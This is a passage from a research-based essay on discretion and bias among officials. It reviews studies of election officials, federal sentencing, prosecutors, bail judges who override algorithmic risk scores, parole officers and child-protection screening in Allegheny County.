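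Lipsky thinks the same pressure encourages bias. Officials who cannot examine every case carefully need a quick way to decide who gets their attention, so they draw on society's stereotypes. Experience then seems to confirm the stereotype, since police who watch young Black men more closely will arrest more of them. Lipsky therefore expects more from training staff to do the job without the stereotype than from abstract seminars on race relations. His account rests on observation and case studies, so it explains how bias could arise but does not measure it. Zacka (2017), in *When the State Meets the Street*, adds that the pressure can narrow a worker's idea of the job. Some workers become indifferent, some become enforcers, and some become caregivers who neglect their other duties.

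### Bending rules for people who seem to deserve it

Between 1996 and 1999, Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno collected stories from 48 police officers, middle-school teachers and vocational rehabilitation counsellors, who help disabled people find work. Each worker prepared two or three accounts of times when a sense of fairness or unfairness had affected a decision. The interviews are archived as *Justice in the Delivery of Government Services*.

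In the resulting book, *Cops, Teachers, Counselors* (2003), the workers explain their decisions by moral judgements about people more than by law or policy. They bent rules and put in extra effort for clients they thought worthy, and often kept to the letter of the rules with those they thought unworthy. Strictness was therefore also a use of discretion, though clients who received the standard treatment could not know that others had received more.

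A caseworker's sense of who is worthy may have little to do with a rule's purpose. A caseworker who grants hardship exceptions only to polite clients who are looking for work has in effect added two conditions that the legislature never passed. But not all officials reason this way. *Walking the Talk of Social Equity?*, an interview study of social service providers in Israel, found that providers gave personal help to clients they considered deserving and, to reduce inequality, also gave it to clients usually considered undeserving.

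Maynard-Moody and Musheno did not choose their 48 workers at random, and the workers chose which stories to tell. The interviews show how officials justify their decisions, but not how often they bend rules or whether one ethnic group benefits more than another. In a later chapter, *'Playing the rules'* (2015), Maynard-Moody and Musheno argue that "discretion" is too narrow a concept for this work because it focuses attention on whether staff comply with policy rather than on the social setting of their judgements. They accept that the same practices produce both fair and unfair results.

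### Experiments on unequal treatment

Researchers can measure unequal treatment by sending officials identical requests under different names. This test is important in election offices because, before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, local administrators in the American South decided case by case who could vote, with race as the determining factor (*Bureaucratic Bias or Voter Side Factors*, 2026).

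In September 2012, White, Nathan and Faller emailed local election officials in 48 states. Half the emails came from José Martinez or Luis Rodriguez, and half from Greg Walsh or Jake Mueller. Some mentioned news about voter identification laws and asked what the sender needed in order to vote. Others asked whether people had to vote in the primary to vote in the general election. *What Do I Need to Vote?* (2014) analyses 6,825 offices in 46 states. Emails from Latino names were about four percentage points less likely to get a reply. The gap was five points for the identification question and two points for the primary question, though the difference between the gaps could be due to chance. Replies to Latino names about identification were also about four points less likely to be fully accurate. Officials more often sidestepped the question, for instance by asking the sender to phone.

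A five-point gap means that about five in every hundred Latino senders got no reply but would have received one under another name. Poor service overall was a bigger problem, since only 46% of all emails about identification got any kind of accurate answer.

White and colleagues found no gap in places under federal supervision. At the time, the Voting Rights Act required some local governments to get federal approval before changing election procedures, and others to provide voting information in Spanish. The gap in these places was an estimated 7.5 points smaller than elsewhere. Supervision may have made officials more careful, but the government had not chosen the places at random. When the researchers compared them only with similar unsupervised places, the estimated difference was 6.6 points and could have been due to chance.

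*Persistent Bias Among Local Election Officials* (Hughes, Gell-Redman and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment eight days before the 2016 election, with 6,439 officials in 44 states and 100 names for each group. Officials answered 61.3% of emails from white names, 61.4% from Black names, 58.4% from Latino names and 50.1% from Arab or Muslim names. The Latino gap was not quite statistically significant alone, but pooling the two experiments shows a clear gap of 4.4 points. The researchers warn that the result for Black names may reflect the method, because a name in an email is a weaker signal of race than a person's appearance.

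A tiny image in each message also recorded whether the official had opened it. Officials were 6.8 percentage points less likely to open emails from Arab or Muslim names than from white ones, but equally likely to open those from Latino names. Much of the disadvantage for Arab and Muslim senders therefore began before the official had read the question. Requiring officials to give reasons for refusals would not help these senders, because an official who leaves an email unopened may not realize they have made a decision.

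The pattern extends beyond election offices but varies considerably. *How Responsive are Political Elites?* (Costa, 2017) pooled experiments on messages to public officials and found that ethnic minorities received fewer replies. *Discrimination Against Black and Hispanic Americans*, a meta-analysis of 78 American experiments in areas including public services, housing and medicine, found that discrimination was greatest in hiring.

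A welfare sanction cuts or stops the benefits of someone who breaks programme rules. In *Deciding to discipline*, Schram, Soss and colleagues (2009) gave case managers in Florida invented cases that varied the client's ethnicity and whether the file contained something discrediting, such as an earlier sanction. The discrediting fact made managers more likely to recommend a sanction if the client was Black or Latina, but not if she was white. State records of real sanctions showed the same pattern for Black clients with an earlier sanction, but mixed results for Latinas. In *Race and the Local Politics of Punishment*, Fording, Soss and Schram (2011) found that the effect of race on sanctions depended heavily on the client's other characteristics, local politics and how much control the state had given local officials.

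The Florida managers' bias would be hard to catch by reviewing files one at a time. An earlier sanction is a legitimate reason to be stricter, so each decision would look sensible. The unfairness appears only when someone compares Black and white clients with the same history.

Records of outcomes can also exaggerate bias. Herndon (2026), a dissertation on how officials check signatures on postal ballots, attributes much of the racial gap in rejections to age, because non-white voters tend to be younger. Yet in Herndon's experiments, members of the public were more willing to accept signatures with white names, even when the signatures were otherwise equivalent. The experiments measured how names affect judgments rather than how often real ballots are rejected, and they did not test the officials who check ballots.

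### Federal sentencing before and after 2005

The US federal courts allow a more direct test of discretion, because the law has changed how much judges have. Until 1987, a federal judge could usually choose any sentence up to the legal maximum without explaining the choice, and appeal courts rarely interfered. Congress then introduced binding sentencing guidelines. A judge rated the seriousness of the offence on a 43-level scale and placed the defendant in one of six categories of criminal history. A table gave the sentencing range for each combination, such as 63 to 78 months for a first offender at level 26. The judge could depart from the range only if the case had a feature the guidelines did not adequately take into account.

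The guidelines made sentences somewhat more consistent. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) estimated that the expected difference between two judges' average sentences fell from 4.9 months (17%) to 3.9 months (11%).

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory federal sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and it made them advisory. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of a crack cocaine offence that carried a maximum of just under 22 years under the guidelines. The judge then found that he had sold far more of the drug than the jury had considered, and the guidelines required at least 30 years. After the ruling, judges still had to calculate the guideline range and explain their sentences, and either side could appeal against an unreasonable sentence. In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the Court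 told appeal courts to give judges considerable leeway.

The economist and legal scholar Crystal Yang studied how judges used this freedom. Many federal courthouses assign cases to judges at random, so over hundreds of cases each judge should see a similar mix of defendants. If one judge still gives much longer sentences than a colleague, the difference probably comes from the judge rather than the cases. In *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), which covers almost 400,000 defendants, Yang found that differences between judges had doubled since the guidelines became advisory. Judges appointed after *Booker* also followed the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under the binding version.

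This is good evidence that discretion makes a sentence depend more on who the judge is, even when judges have to explain themselves, but not that sentences became less accurate or less fair on average. If the guidelines were too harsh for a certain kind of defendant and only half the judges corrected for it, sentences would become less consistent but, on average, closer to just.

Researchers disagree about whether *Booker* widened racial gaps in sentencing. Yang's *Free at Last?* (2015) reports that the gap between Black and white defendants with similar cases grew by almost two months, or about 4% of the average sentence. In 2012, the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, reported a much larger change. It estimated that Black men's sentences were less than 6% longer than similar white men's in 2003 and 2004, and nearly 20% longer after *Gall*. But Starr and Rehavi's *Mandatory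 Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013) found no evidence that the gap had grown.

The dispute is partly about which cases count as similar. The Commission compared defendants with the same recommended sentence under the guidelines. Suppose police arrest two men with the same quantity of drugs. The prosecutor's charging decisions lead to a recommended sentence of 120 months for one and 70 for the other, and the judge follows both recommendations. A study that adjusts for the recommended sentence will show no disparity, although one man serves 50 months longer for the same conduct. Starr and Rehavi therefore compared people from the time of arrest.

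The choice of dates also matters. The Commission's figures start from a period when Congress had temporarily made it even harder for judges to go below the guidelines, beginning in 2003. Ulmer, Light and Kramer (2011), in *Racial Disparity in the Wake of the Booker/Fanfan Decision*, found that the gap in sentence length was no wider after *Booker* than it had been before 2003. Starr and Rehavi looked for a sudden change at the time of the ruling, which separates its effect from longer trends but could miss a gradual change. Yang found larger racial gaps among judges appointed after *Booker*, who joined the courts gradually. The evidence is therefore fairly strong against a large, immediate increase but leaves open a smaller, gradual one.

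### Prosecutors and the choice of charge

When the sentence follows from the charge, whoever chooses the charge largely determines the punishment. *Booker* did not affect mandatory minimums, which Congress sets by statute and which bind judges regardless of what the guidelines recommend. One of the few ways a defendant can get a sentence below the minimum is to help the authorities with other cases, and even then the prosecutor usually has to request the lower sentence.

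Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, followed federal cases from arrest to sentence. Black defendants received sentences almost 10% longer than white defendants arrested for the same crimes and with similar criminal records. Prosecutors' initial charging decisions explained most of this difference. The odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum were 1.75 times as high for Black arrestees. Yang (2014) also found that prosecutors seemed to use these charges selectively, depending on the judge.

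Prosecutors also adapt when the binding rule changes. In 2010 Congress raised the amount of crack cocaine that triggers a ten-year minimum from 50 grams to 280. Tuttle (2019), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, found that the share of cases recorded at or just above 280 grams then rose sharply, and more for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white ones. Drug dealers had little reason to start carrying exactly that amount, and Tuttle traces the change to how some prosecutors built their cases.

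Judges explain their sentences in open court and defendants can appeal them, but prosecutors do not have to explain their choice of charge, and courts almost never overturn it. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), a Kentucky prosecutor offered to recommend five years for Paul Hayes, who was accused of passing a forged cheque for $88.30, if Hayes pleaded guilty. Otherwise, the prosecutor would charge him as a habitual criminal, which carried a mandatory life sentence. Hayes refused and received life, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Kentucky law gave the judge no choice of sentence, but the prosecutor could still choose between five years and life.

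The studies of charging, like the email experiments, therefore concern discretion that officials use without giving reasons or facing review. They are weak evidence against letting a caseworker override software if the caseworker must record a reason and a supervisor checks it. Yang's finding about differences between judges is more relevant, because federal judges give reasons and face review. It suggests that reasons and light review do not make officials consistent. None of these studies compares the same officials with and without a duty to give reasons, so they cannot show how much difference that duty makes. The supervised election offices come closest to this, but federal supervision involved much more than giving reasons.

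### Uneven mercy and equal severity

Some philosophers object to mercy by officials even when nobody is prejudiced. In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton, Jeffrie Murphy contrasts a judge with a creditor. A creditor may forgive a debt because the money is his own. The public has given the judge the task of doing justice, so a judge who imposes less than justice requires gives away something that belongs to others. Ross Harrison's objection to treating like cases differently also applies to mercy that varies from judge to judge. If a judge halves one defendant's sentence because he reminds her of her son, another defendant sentenced for the same crime can fairly complain, even if he deserves his own sentence.

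Ernest van den Haag rejects this complaint in *The Ultimate Punishment* (1986), a defence of the death penalty. He argues that guilt is personal, so a murderer who deserves to die suffers no injustice because another murderer escapes. He meant to defend harsh punishment against the charge of unequal treatment, but his argument defends uneven mercy equally well. Stephen Nathanson had already answered an earlier version in *Does It Matter If the Death Penalty Is Arbitrarily Administered?* (1985), arguing that justice also depends on how the state treats people relative to one another. Nathanson's answer is most convincing where race affects who is spared, because the state is then punishing Black offenders more harshly for the same crime.

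The argument against uneven mercy assumes that the full punishment is deserved. If it is too harsh, imposing it on everyone is equal but still unjust. For years federal law treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, although they are two forms of the same drug. About four in five federal crack defendants were Black, so even judges who applied the rule consistently would have produced a large racial gap. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, Derrick Kimbrough faced 19 to 22.5 years for offences involving crack and a gun. With the same amount of powder, the range would have been about eight to nine years. The judge gave him 15 years, the lowest sentence the law allowed, and in *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007) the Supreme Court held that judges could reject the guidelines' ratio as too harsh.

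Kimbrough's shorter sentence was a hardship exception, because the judge thought the rule itself was disproportionate. That reason applied equally to every other crack defendant, so anyone could see whether other judges were acting on it. A judge who reduces a sentence because a defendant looks sorry gives a reason that nobody else can check or easily apply to the next case. In 2010 Congress changed the rule, cutting the ratio to 18 to 1, but the new law did not cover people already serving mandatory minimums under the old ratio. Until Congress let them apply for shorter sentences in 2018, their main hope was presidential clemency.

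## Bail judges who overrule risk scores

Sentencing judges pursue several aims, including punishment and deterrence, so researchers can rarely say which departures from the guidelines were mistakes. Bail decisions are easier to check. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins or drug treatment, demand a deposit (money bail) or order detention. The aim is to release people unless they are likely to miss court or commit a crime before trial. Researchers call both outcomes pretrial misconduct and can look up missed hearings and new arrests in official records.

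Many American judges now see a risk score before they decide on bail. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the best-known tools, adds up points for age and criminal history. A further step turns the score into a recommendation. As Albright (2025) stresses in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a score estimates how likely misconduct is, while a recommendation also depends on how much risk its designers were willing to accept.

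The scores are moderately good at ranking defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools with "area under the curve" values between 0.64 and 0.73. This means that, given one defendant who went on to commit misconduct and one who did not, a tool scores the first higher about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The missing outcomes

To tell whether overrides help, researchers need to know how each defendant would behave if released, but they can observe this only for defendants a judge released. This difficulty, known as the selective-labels problem, also weakened the Pennsylvania parole figures.

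Suppose a judge and an algorithm assess the same 100 defendants. Each would release 80, but they disagree about 20. The judge releases ten whom the algorithm would detain, and detains ten whom it would release. Court records show how the released ten behaved, but nobody knows what the detained ten would have done. A researcher who assumes that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores may overrate the algorithm. The judge may have detained them for a good reason that the score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness, which would make them riskier than their scores suggest.

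Researchers also have to know what the judge was trying to achieve, because a judge who releases a risky defendant so that the defendant can keep his job may have judged the risk correctly.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) addressed both problems in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, they chose bail cases in which the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The courts also assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases many people whom a strict one would detain, so the researchers could use the lenient judges' cases to see how such people behave when released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, they tried a range of assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved if released.

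"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" reports simulations in which an algorithm could cut misconduct (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without more misconduct. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people accused of something serious as dangerous. Stricter judges detained additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next riskiest defendants. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, as Dawes had found with other experts.

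Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing only the decisions affected by those errors gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Replacing every decision gave better or worse results depending on how one weighs detention against misconduct.

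Both studies used the algorithm as a substitute for the judge. Neither shows what happens when judges see a score and may overrule it.

### Comparing 62 judges with an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations. The 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest risk score for new crime. Judges released 54% of these defendants. They also detained 12% of those the algorithm recommended releasing, in some cases by setting bail that the defendant did not pay. Overall, they overrode 18% of recommendations.

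The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The judges therefore got most of their additional information from parts of the report that the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charge, the defendant's address and warnings from a pretrial officer.

A judge may override the algorithm simply because she wants fewer people in jail. To separate that preference from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. The effect of her overrides is then

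Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the judge's release rate)

where M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. A positive Δ means that the judge chose worse than the algorithm would have.

The first M is in the court records. The second includes people the judge detained, so the researchers had to estimate it. Within any shift, chance largely determined which judge heard a case, as in Yang's earlier study of sentencing. The researchers took everyone below a given score and plotted each judge's release rate for that group against the misconduct rate among those she released. A judge who released the whole group would reveal its true misconduct rate, but the researchers can estimate that rate without such a judge by drawing a line through the 62 points and extending it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for different scores to cover the range of release rates among the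 judges. Finally, they adjusted for chance, which can make a judge with few cases look skilled or unskilled.

Angelova and colleagues found that overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the margin of error on that figure runs from roughly 40% to nearly 100%.

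The results imply, oddly, that the defendants judges detained would have been less likely to commit misconduct than those they released. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. For both figures to be right, the detained defendants would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%, though an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change that rate by about six points. Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants but raised total misconduct from about 13.2 to 14.7 cases per hundred defendants.

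The main finding held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only violent crime, or all misconduct weighted by its cost to society. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases also predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

A more sophisticated algorithm lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 points and would have beaten about 95% of the judges. The city's simple points system was thus close to what a modern method could achieve with the same facts.

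### What the better judges noticed

The researchers could not identify the best judges precisely, so they divided all 62 into two groups. They called a judge high-skill if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This standard is generous, so the high-skill group probably includes some judges who were slightly worse than the algorithm. As a group, the high-skill judges still lowered misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, while the low-skill judges raised it by 3.5.

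The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the recorded facts in much the same way. A cap on overrides would therefore have restricted both groups equally. Experience, political party and a law degree did not predict skill. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but this could be chance because the researchers tested many characteristics.

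The difference seems to come from private information, meaning facts that the judges had and the algorithm lacked. The researchers modeled each group's usual decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. Low-skill judges did worse than the model of their decisions, while high-skill judges did better than theirs, which suggests that the high-skill judges had useful private information when they departed from their usual decisions.

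Low-skill judges were harder on defendants who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was very useful for predicting risk. They were also more willing than their colleagues to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill group gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and finances, and less to race.

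Irrelevant events also affected the low-skill judges. After police arrested another defendant, already on pretrial release, for a crime such as murder or rape, the low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants, and misconduct among the people released did not noticeably fall.

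High-skill judges set money bail less often than other judges and ordered supervision or drug and alcohol treatment more often. Treatment may itself keep a defendant out of trouble, so part of these judges' advantage could come from helping the people they released rather than from choosing them well. The city's algorithm could not have matched that help, since the most it recommended for people it would release was regular check-ins.

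### A randomised trial in Dane County

The city study relies on extending a line beyond most of the data, a problem that a randomised trial partly avoids. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report interim results from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation in a randomly selected subset of cases. The same judge decided cases with and without the advice, choosing between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases people without a deposit. The data cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

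The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen the recommendation, and in 24.5% when the judge had. Only the second figure measures overrides. About 70% of the disagreements in each group were cases where the tool recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond.

Randomisation makes it possible to compare the two groups without knowing what everyone would have done. Let q be the unknown share of people who would commit misconduct on a signature bond. Let B be the share who get cash bail, and m the share who get a signature bond and then commit misconduct. The judge has wrongly released m. Of the people given cash bail, q − m would have committed misconduct, so the other B − (q − m) got it unnecessarily. The total share of errors is

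m + B − (q − m) = B − q + 2m

Assignment to the groups was random, so q should be the same in both and cancels out when the researchers subtract one total from the other. They can observe everything that remains.

The advice made no significant difference to accuracy. The judge set cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without it, and misconduct among people on signature bonds hardly changed. Richard Berk's *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (2017), however, concluded that computer forecasts changed which prisoners Pennsylvania's parole board released and appeared to reduce rearrests.

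The recommendation never decided a case alone in Dane County, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how well it would have done. Even at the favourable end of that range, it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. It would also have made more errors overall in predicting violent crime. The researchers gave the same facts to the language model Llama 3, and it was also harsher than the judge.

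### Why the two studies disagree

The city study found that nearly all judges choose worse than an algorithm, while the Dane County trial found that an algorithm's recommendation is worse than a judge's decision. Both findings can be true because the studies tested different things. The city study compared how well judges and the algorithm rank defendants when the number released is the same. The Dane County trial tested the recommendation as issued, which includes its designers' view of how much risk is too much.

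In an invented example, 10 out of 100 defendants would miss court without cash bail. The judge sets bail for 20 of the 100. The score ranks defendants slightly better than the judge does, but its designers recommend bail for the 40 with the highest scores.

| Who gets bail | Would have missed court | Bail unnecessary | Wrongly released | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's 20 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
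| The 20 highest scores | 6 | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| The 40 highest scores | 8 | 32 | 2 | 34 |

Choosing 20 people by score gives better results than having the judge choose 20, and a study like the one in the city would report this comparison. Choosing 40 people by score gives much worse results than the judge's choices, and a trial like the one in Dane County would report that comparison.

The real figures fit this pattern. The city's algorithm recommended detention for 16% of defendants and the judges detained 17%, so they were about equally harsh. In Dane County the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%. When both kinds of error count equally, setting bail for one more person reduces total errors only if that person was more likely than not to commit misconduct. New violent crime occurred in about 5% of cases, so a harsher recommendation was almost certain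 to score badly on that outcome.

The researchers also varied how much weight they gave each type of error. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better than the recommendation only if an unnecessary bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a wrongful release. Below that ratio, the results were inconclusive. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. The recommendation was not clearly better at any weight they tried.

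The Dane County trial had only one judge. If one judge in ten can beat an algorithm, a trial with a single judge may happen to include one who can. The result is strong evidence that this advice did not help this judge, but it reveals little about how other judges would do. The trial also did not test whether the judge would beat the same score with a higher threshold for bail. A court in Dane County's position could raise the threshold before deciding whether to keep the judge's power to override.

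### Who takes the blame

Recommendations can also change decisions when they give judges no new information. Kentucky's judges already had access to ratings of low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new policy recommended against money bail for everyone rated low or moderate, but the ratings did not change. Albright reasoned that the recommendation should have had no effect if judges used the tool only for its predictions.

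Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk ones. The policy also required judges to look at the ratings, so part of this increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the cases where they hadn't, the recommendation alone still increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions even became about 15 percentage points more common for people with no risk factors who were accused of minor offences, although their low risk was obvious.

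Albright argues that the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, a judge who followed the official advice can share responsibility with whoever wrote it. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because nobody measured blame. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as what the state wanted and followed it for that reason.

Elections provide some further support. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. The selective-labels problem keeps wrongful detentions hidden, which helps explain why a nervous judge would lean towards detention rather than risk a wrongful release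 that could end up in the news.

An override may not protect the defendant from the original score. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), staff in Catalonia's prisons sometimes lowered a high score from the region's tool, RisCanvi, and gave their reasons. Prosecutors then cited the original score to oppose release in parole proceedings. An agency that allows overrides therefore has to decide which result later officials will see and whether they will also see the reasons for the override.

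The effect of a recommendation may also fade. In an earlier study of the Kentucky policy, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that the policy changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the share of defendants released, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar decline in Virginia, where judges followed a sentencing tool less over time. They conclude that existing studies of courts show little sign of automation bias. Albright's results do not contradict this, because a judge who follows advice for protection may know that it could be wrong.

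### Overrides and racial gaps

The Virginia tool recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that when judges departed from its advice, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Some judges may have known relevant facts that the researchers did not, but those facts would have to differ by race to explain the whole gap.

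Removing judges' power to override risk scores would not necessarily narrow racial gaps. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations tended to impose unnecessary cash bail, especially on non-white arrestees. If the county had made the recommendations binding, judges could not have treated those arrestees more leniently.

The city study allows a closer comparison because Angelova and colleagues estimated racial gaps in release among defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of the judges produced smaller gaps than the algorithm would have. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, so at least in this court, judges did not have to sacrifice one for the other. The overrides that widened racial gaps were often bad predictions as well.

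### Overrides by parole officers

Bail judges have only minutes with a defendant or a file, but a parole officer may know someone for years. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined whether officers in Georgia made better use of their discretion. An algorithm scored people leaving prison from 1 to 10 and recommended one of three levels of supervision, which the officer could raise or lower. The study covers 8,352 people whose scores were next to a boundary between levels.

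People whom officers moved to stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be rearrested within three years than people whose recommended level officers kept. People moved to lighter supervision did about as well as those whose level was kept. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers were identifying people who needed more attention and saving resources on others.

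The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Officers chose whom to override, and the study compares those people with everyone else. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers would pick riskier people for stricter supervision, so the true benefit should be larger than estimated. But in their own data, the people officers moved to stricter supervision were older and had fewer earlier arrests for felonies, property crime and drugs, though more for violence, so they may have been less likely to be arrested again anyway. The estimated benefit also shrank from 8 points to 5 as the researchers adjusted for more differences. Closer supervision might also help anyone who gets it, in which case the officers' choice of people added nothing.

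Other studies find that overrides make risk levels worse at predicting reoffending. McCafferty (2017), in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, found that young offenders' original risk levels in Ohio predicted reoffending better than the levels staff had adjusted. *Risk Assessment Overrides* reports a similar decline in predictive accuracy among people under federal supervision.

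These results can make an officer's good decision look like a bad forecast. Suppose an officer correctly sees that a man is about to relapse and raises his risk level, and the extra visits keep him out of trouble. The statistics will show a high-risk person who did not reoffend. Bail research has less of this problem because it mainly compares releasing people with detaining them. An agency could measure parole officers' skill by recording their proposed overrides and carrying out a random selection of them.

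### What a misconduct rate leaves out

All these studies rely on imperfect records of outcomes. Police do not learn of every crime, and they make more arrests in places they patrol heavily. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore place more trust in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on policing. But a defendant may miss a court date by fleeing, by forgetting a letter or, like the Texas defendant who was in custody elsewhere, through no fault of their own.

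The meaning of a risk score also depends on the outcome the tool was built to predict. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that the developer of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, built its scale to predict any new misdemeanour or felony within two years. A judge who overrides a high score because the likely offence is shoplifting may still agree with the prediction.

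A misconduct rate also doesn't measure the cost of detention. Angelova and colleagues estimate that letting the algorithm decide, at the judges' existing release rates, would prevent about 300 incidents of misconduct a year, worth about $2.8 million. Releasing everybody would free about 1,950 more people a year and add about $58 million in earnings and benefits, before counting any harm those people might do. If each of them committed one offence, that harm would cost about $18 million at the study's average cost per incident. That average is deliberately conservative, so the real difference could be smaller. Still, the figures suggest that the number of people a court detains, which a comparison at equal release rates holds fixed, matters far more than whether a judge or an algorithm picks them.

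The city's law told judges to consider only risk, so the study counts a hardship exception as a mistake. If a judge releases a single mother because her children would otherwise go into care, and detains a man who is slightly less likely to miss court, the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge releases will rise. The researchers checked whether such aims could explain the results by examining judges' performance separately by defendants' race, age, education and seriousness of charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Aims tied to those characteristics are therefore unlikely to account for most of the gap, but the researchers did not look at parents separately.

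## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County

Bail judges often have only a short report, a risk score and a few minutes. Staff who screen calls about neglected children in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, know more about each case because they speak to the caller and can search the family's records. For 17 months, the county's software showed them some wrong scores, which created an unplanned test of whether overrides protect people from system errors.

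### How the county screens a report

State law requires the county, which includes Pittsburgh, to investigate every report that meets its definition of child abuse. Most reports instead allege neglect, and for these the staff decide whether to send an investigator to the home. They send one in a little under half of cases. An unnecessary visit can traumatize a family, while a missed case may leave a child in danger.

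Until August 2016, screeners relied on their own judgement. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that they could look up relatives' arrests, earlier reports and other records in a county database, but had little guidance on how to use them. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built, now turns those records into a score from 1 to 20. The first version made two predictions for each child: how likely a court was to remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, and how likely someone was to report the child again if it did not. Screeners saw the highest score for any child in the report.

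*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that the caseworker runs the tool only after gathering information, judging the child's safety and recommending whether to investigate. A supervisor then reviews the report with the score and makes the final decision.

As Rittenhouse and her co-authors describe the current system, the tool predicts only removal from home. If the score is above 17 and the report includes a child of 16 or under, the screen shows a high-risk notice instead of a number. The county then investigates by default, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to. A low score in a family without young children produces a notice recommending no investigation, which staff can override without a supervisor's approval. In all other cases, staff see the number and no recommendation.

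### Seventeen months of faulty scores

From the tool's launch until December 2017, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the calculation could omit parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports in which staff had a real choice. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

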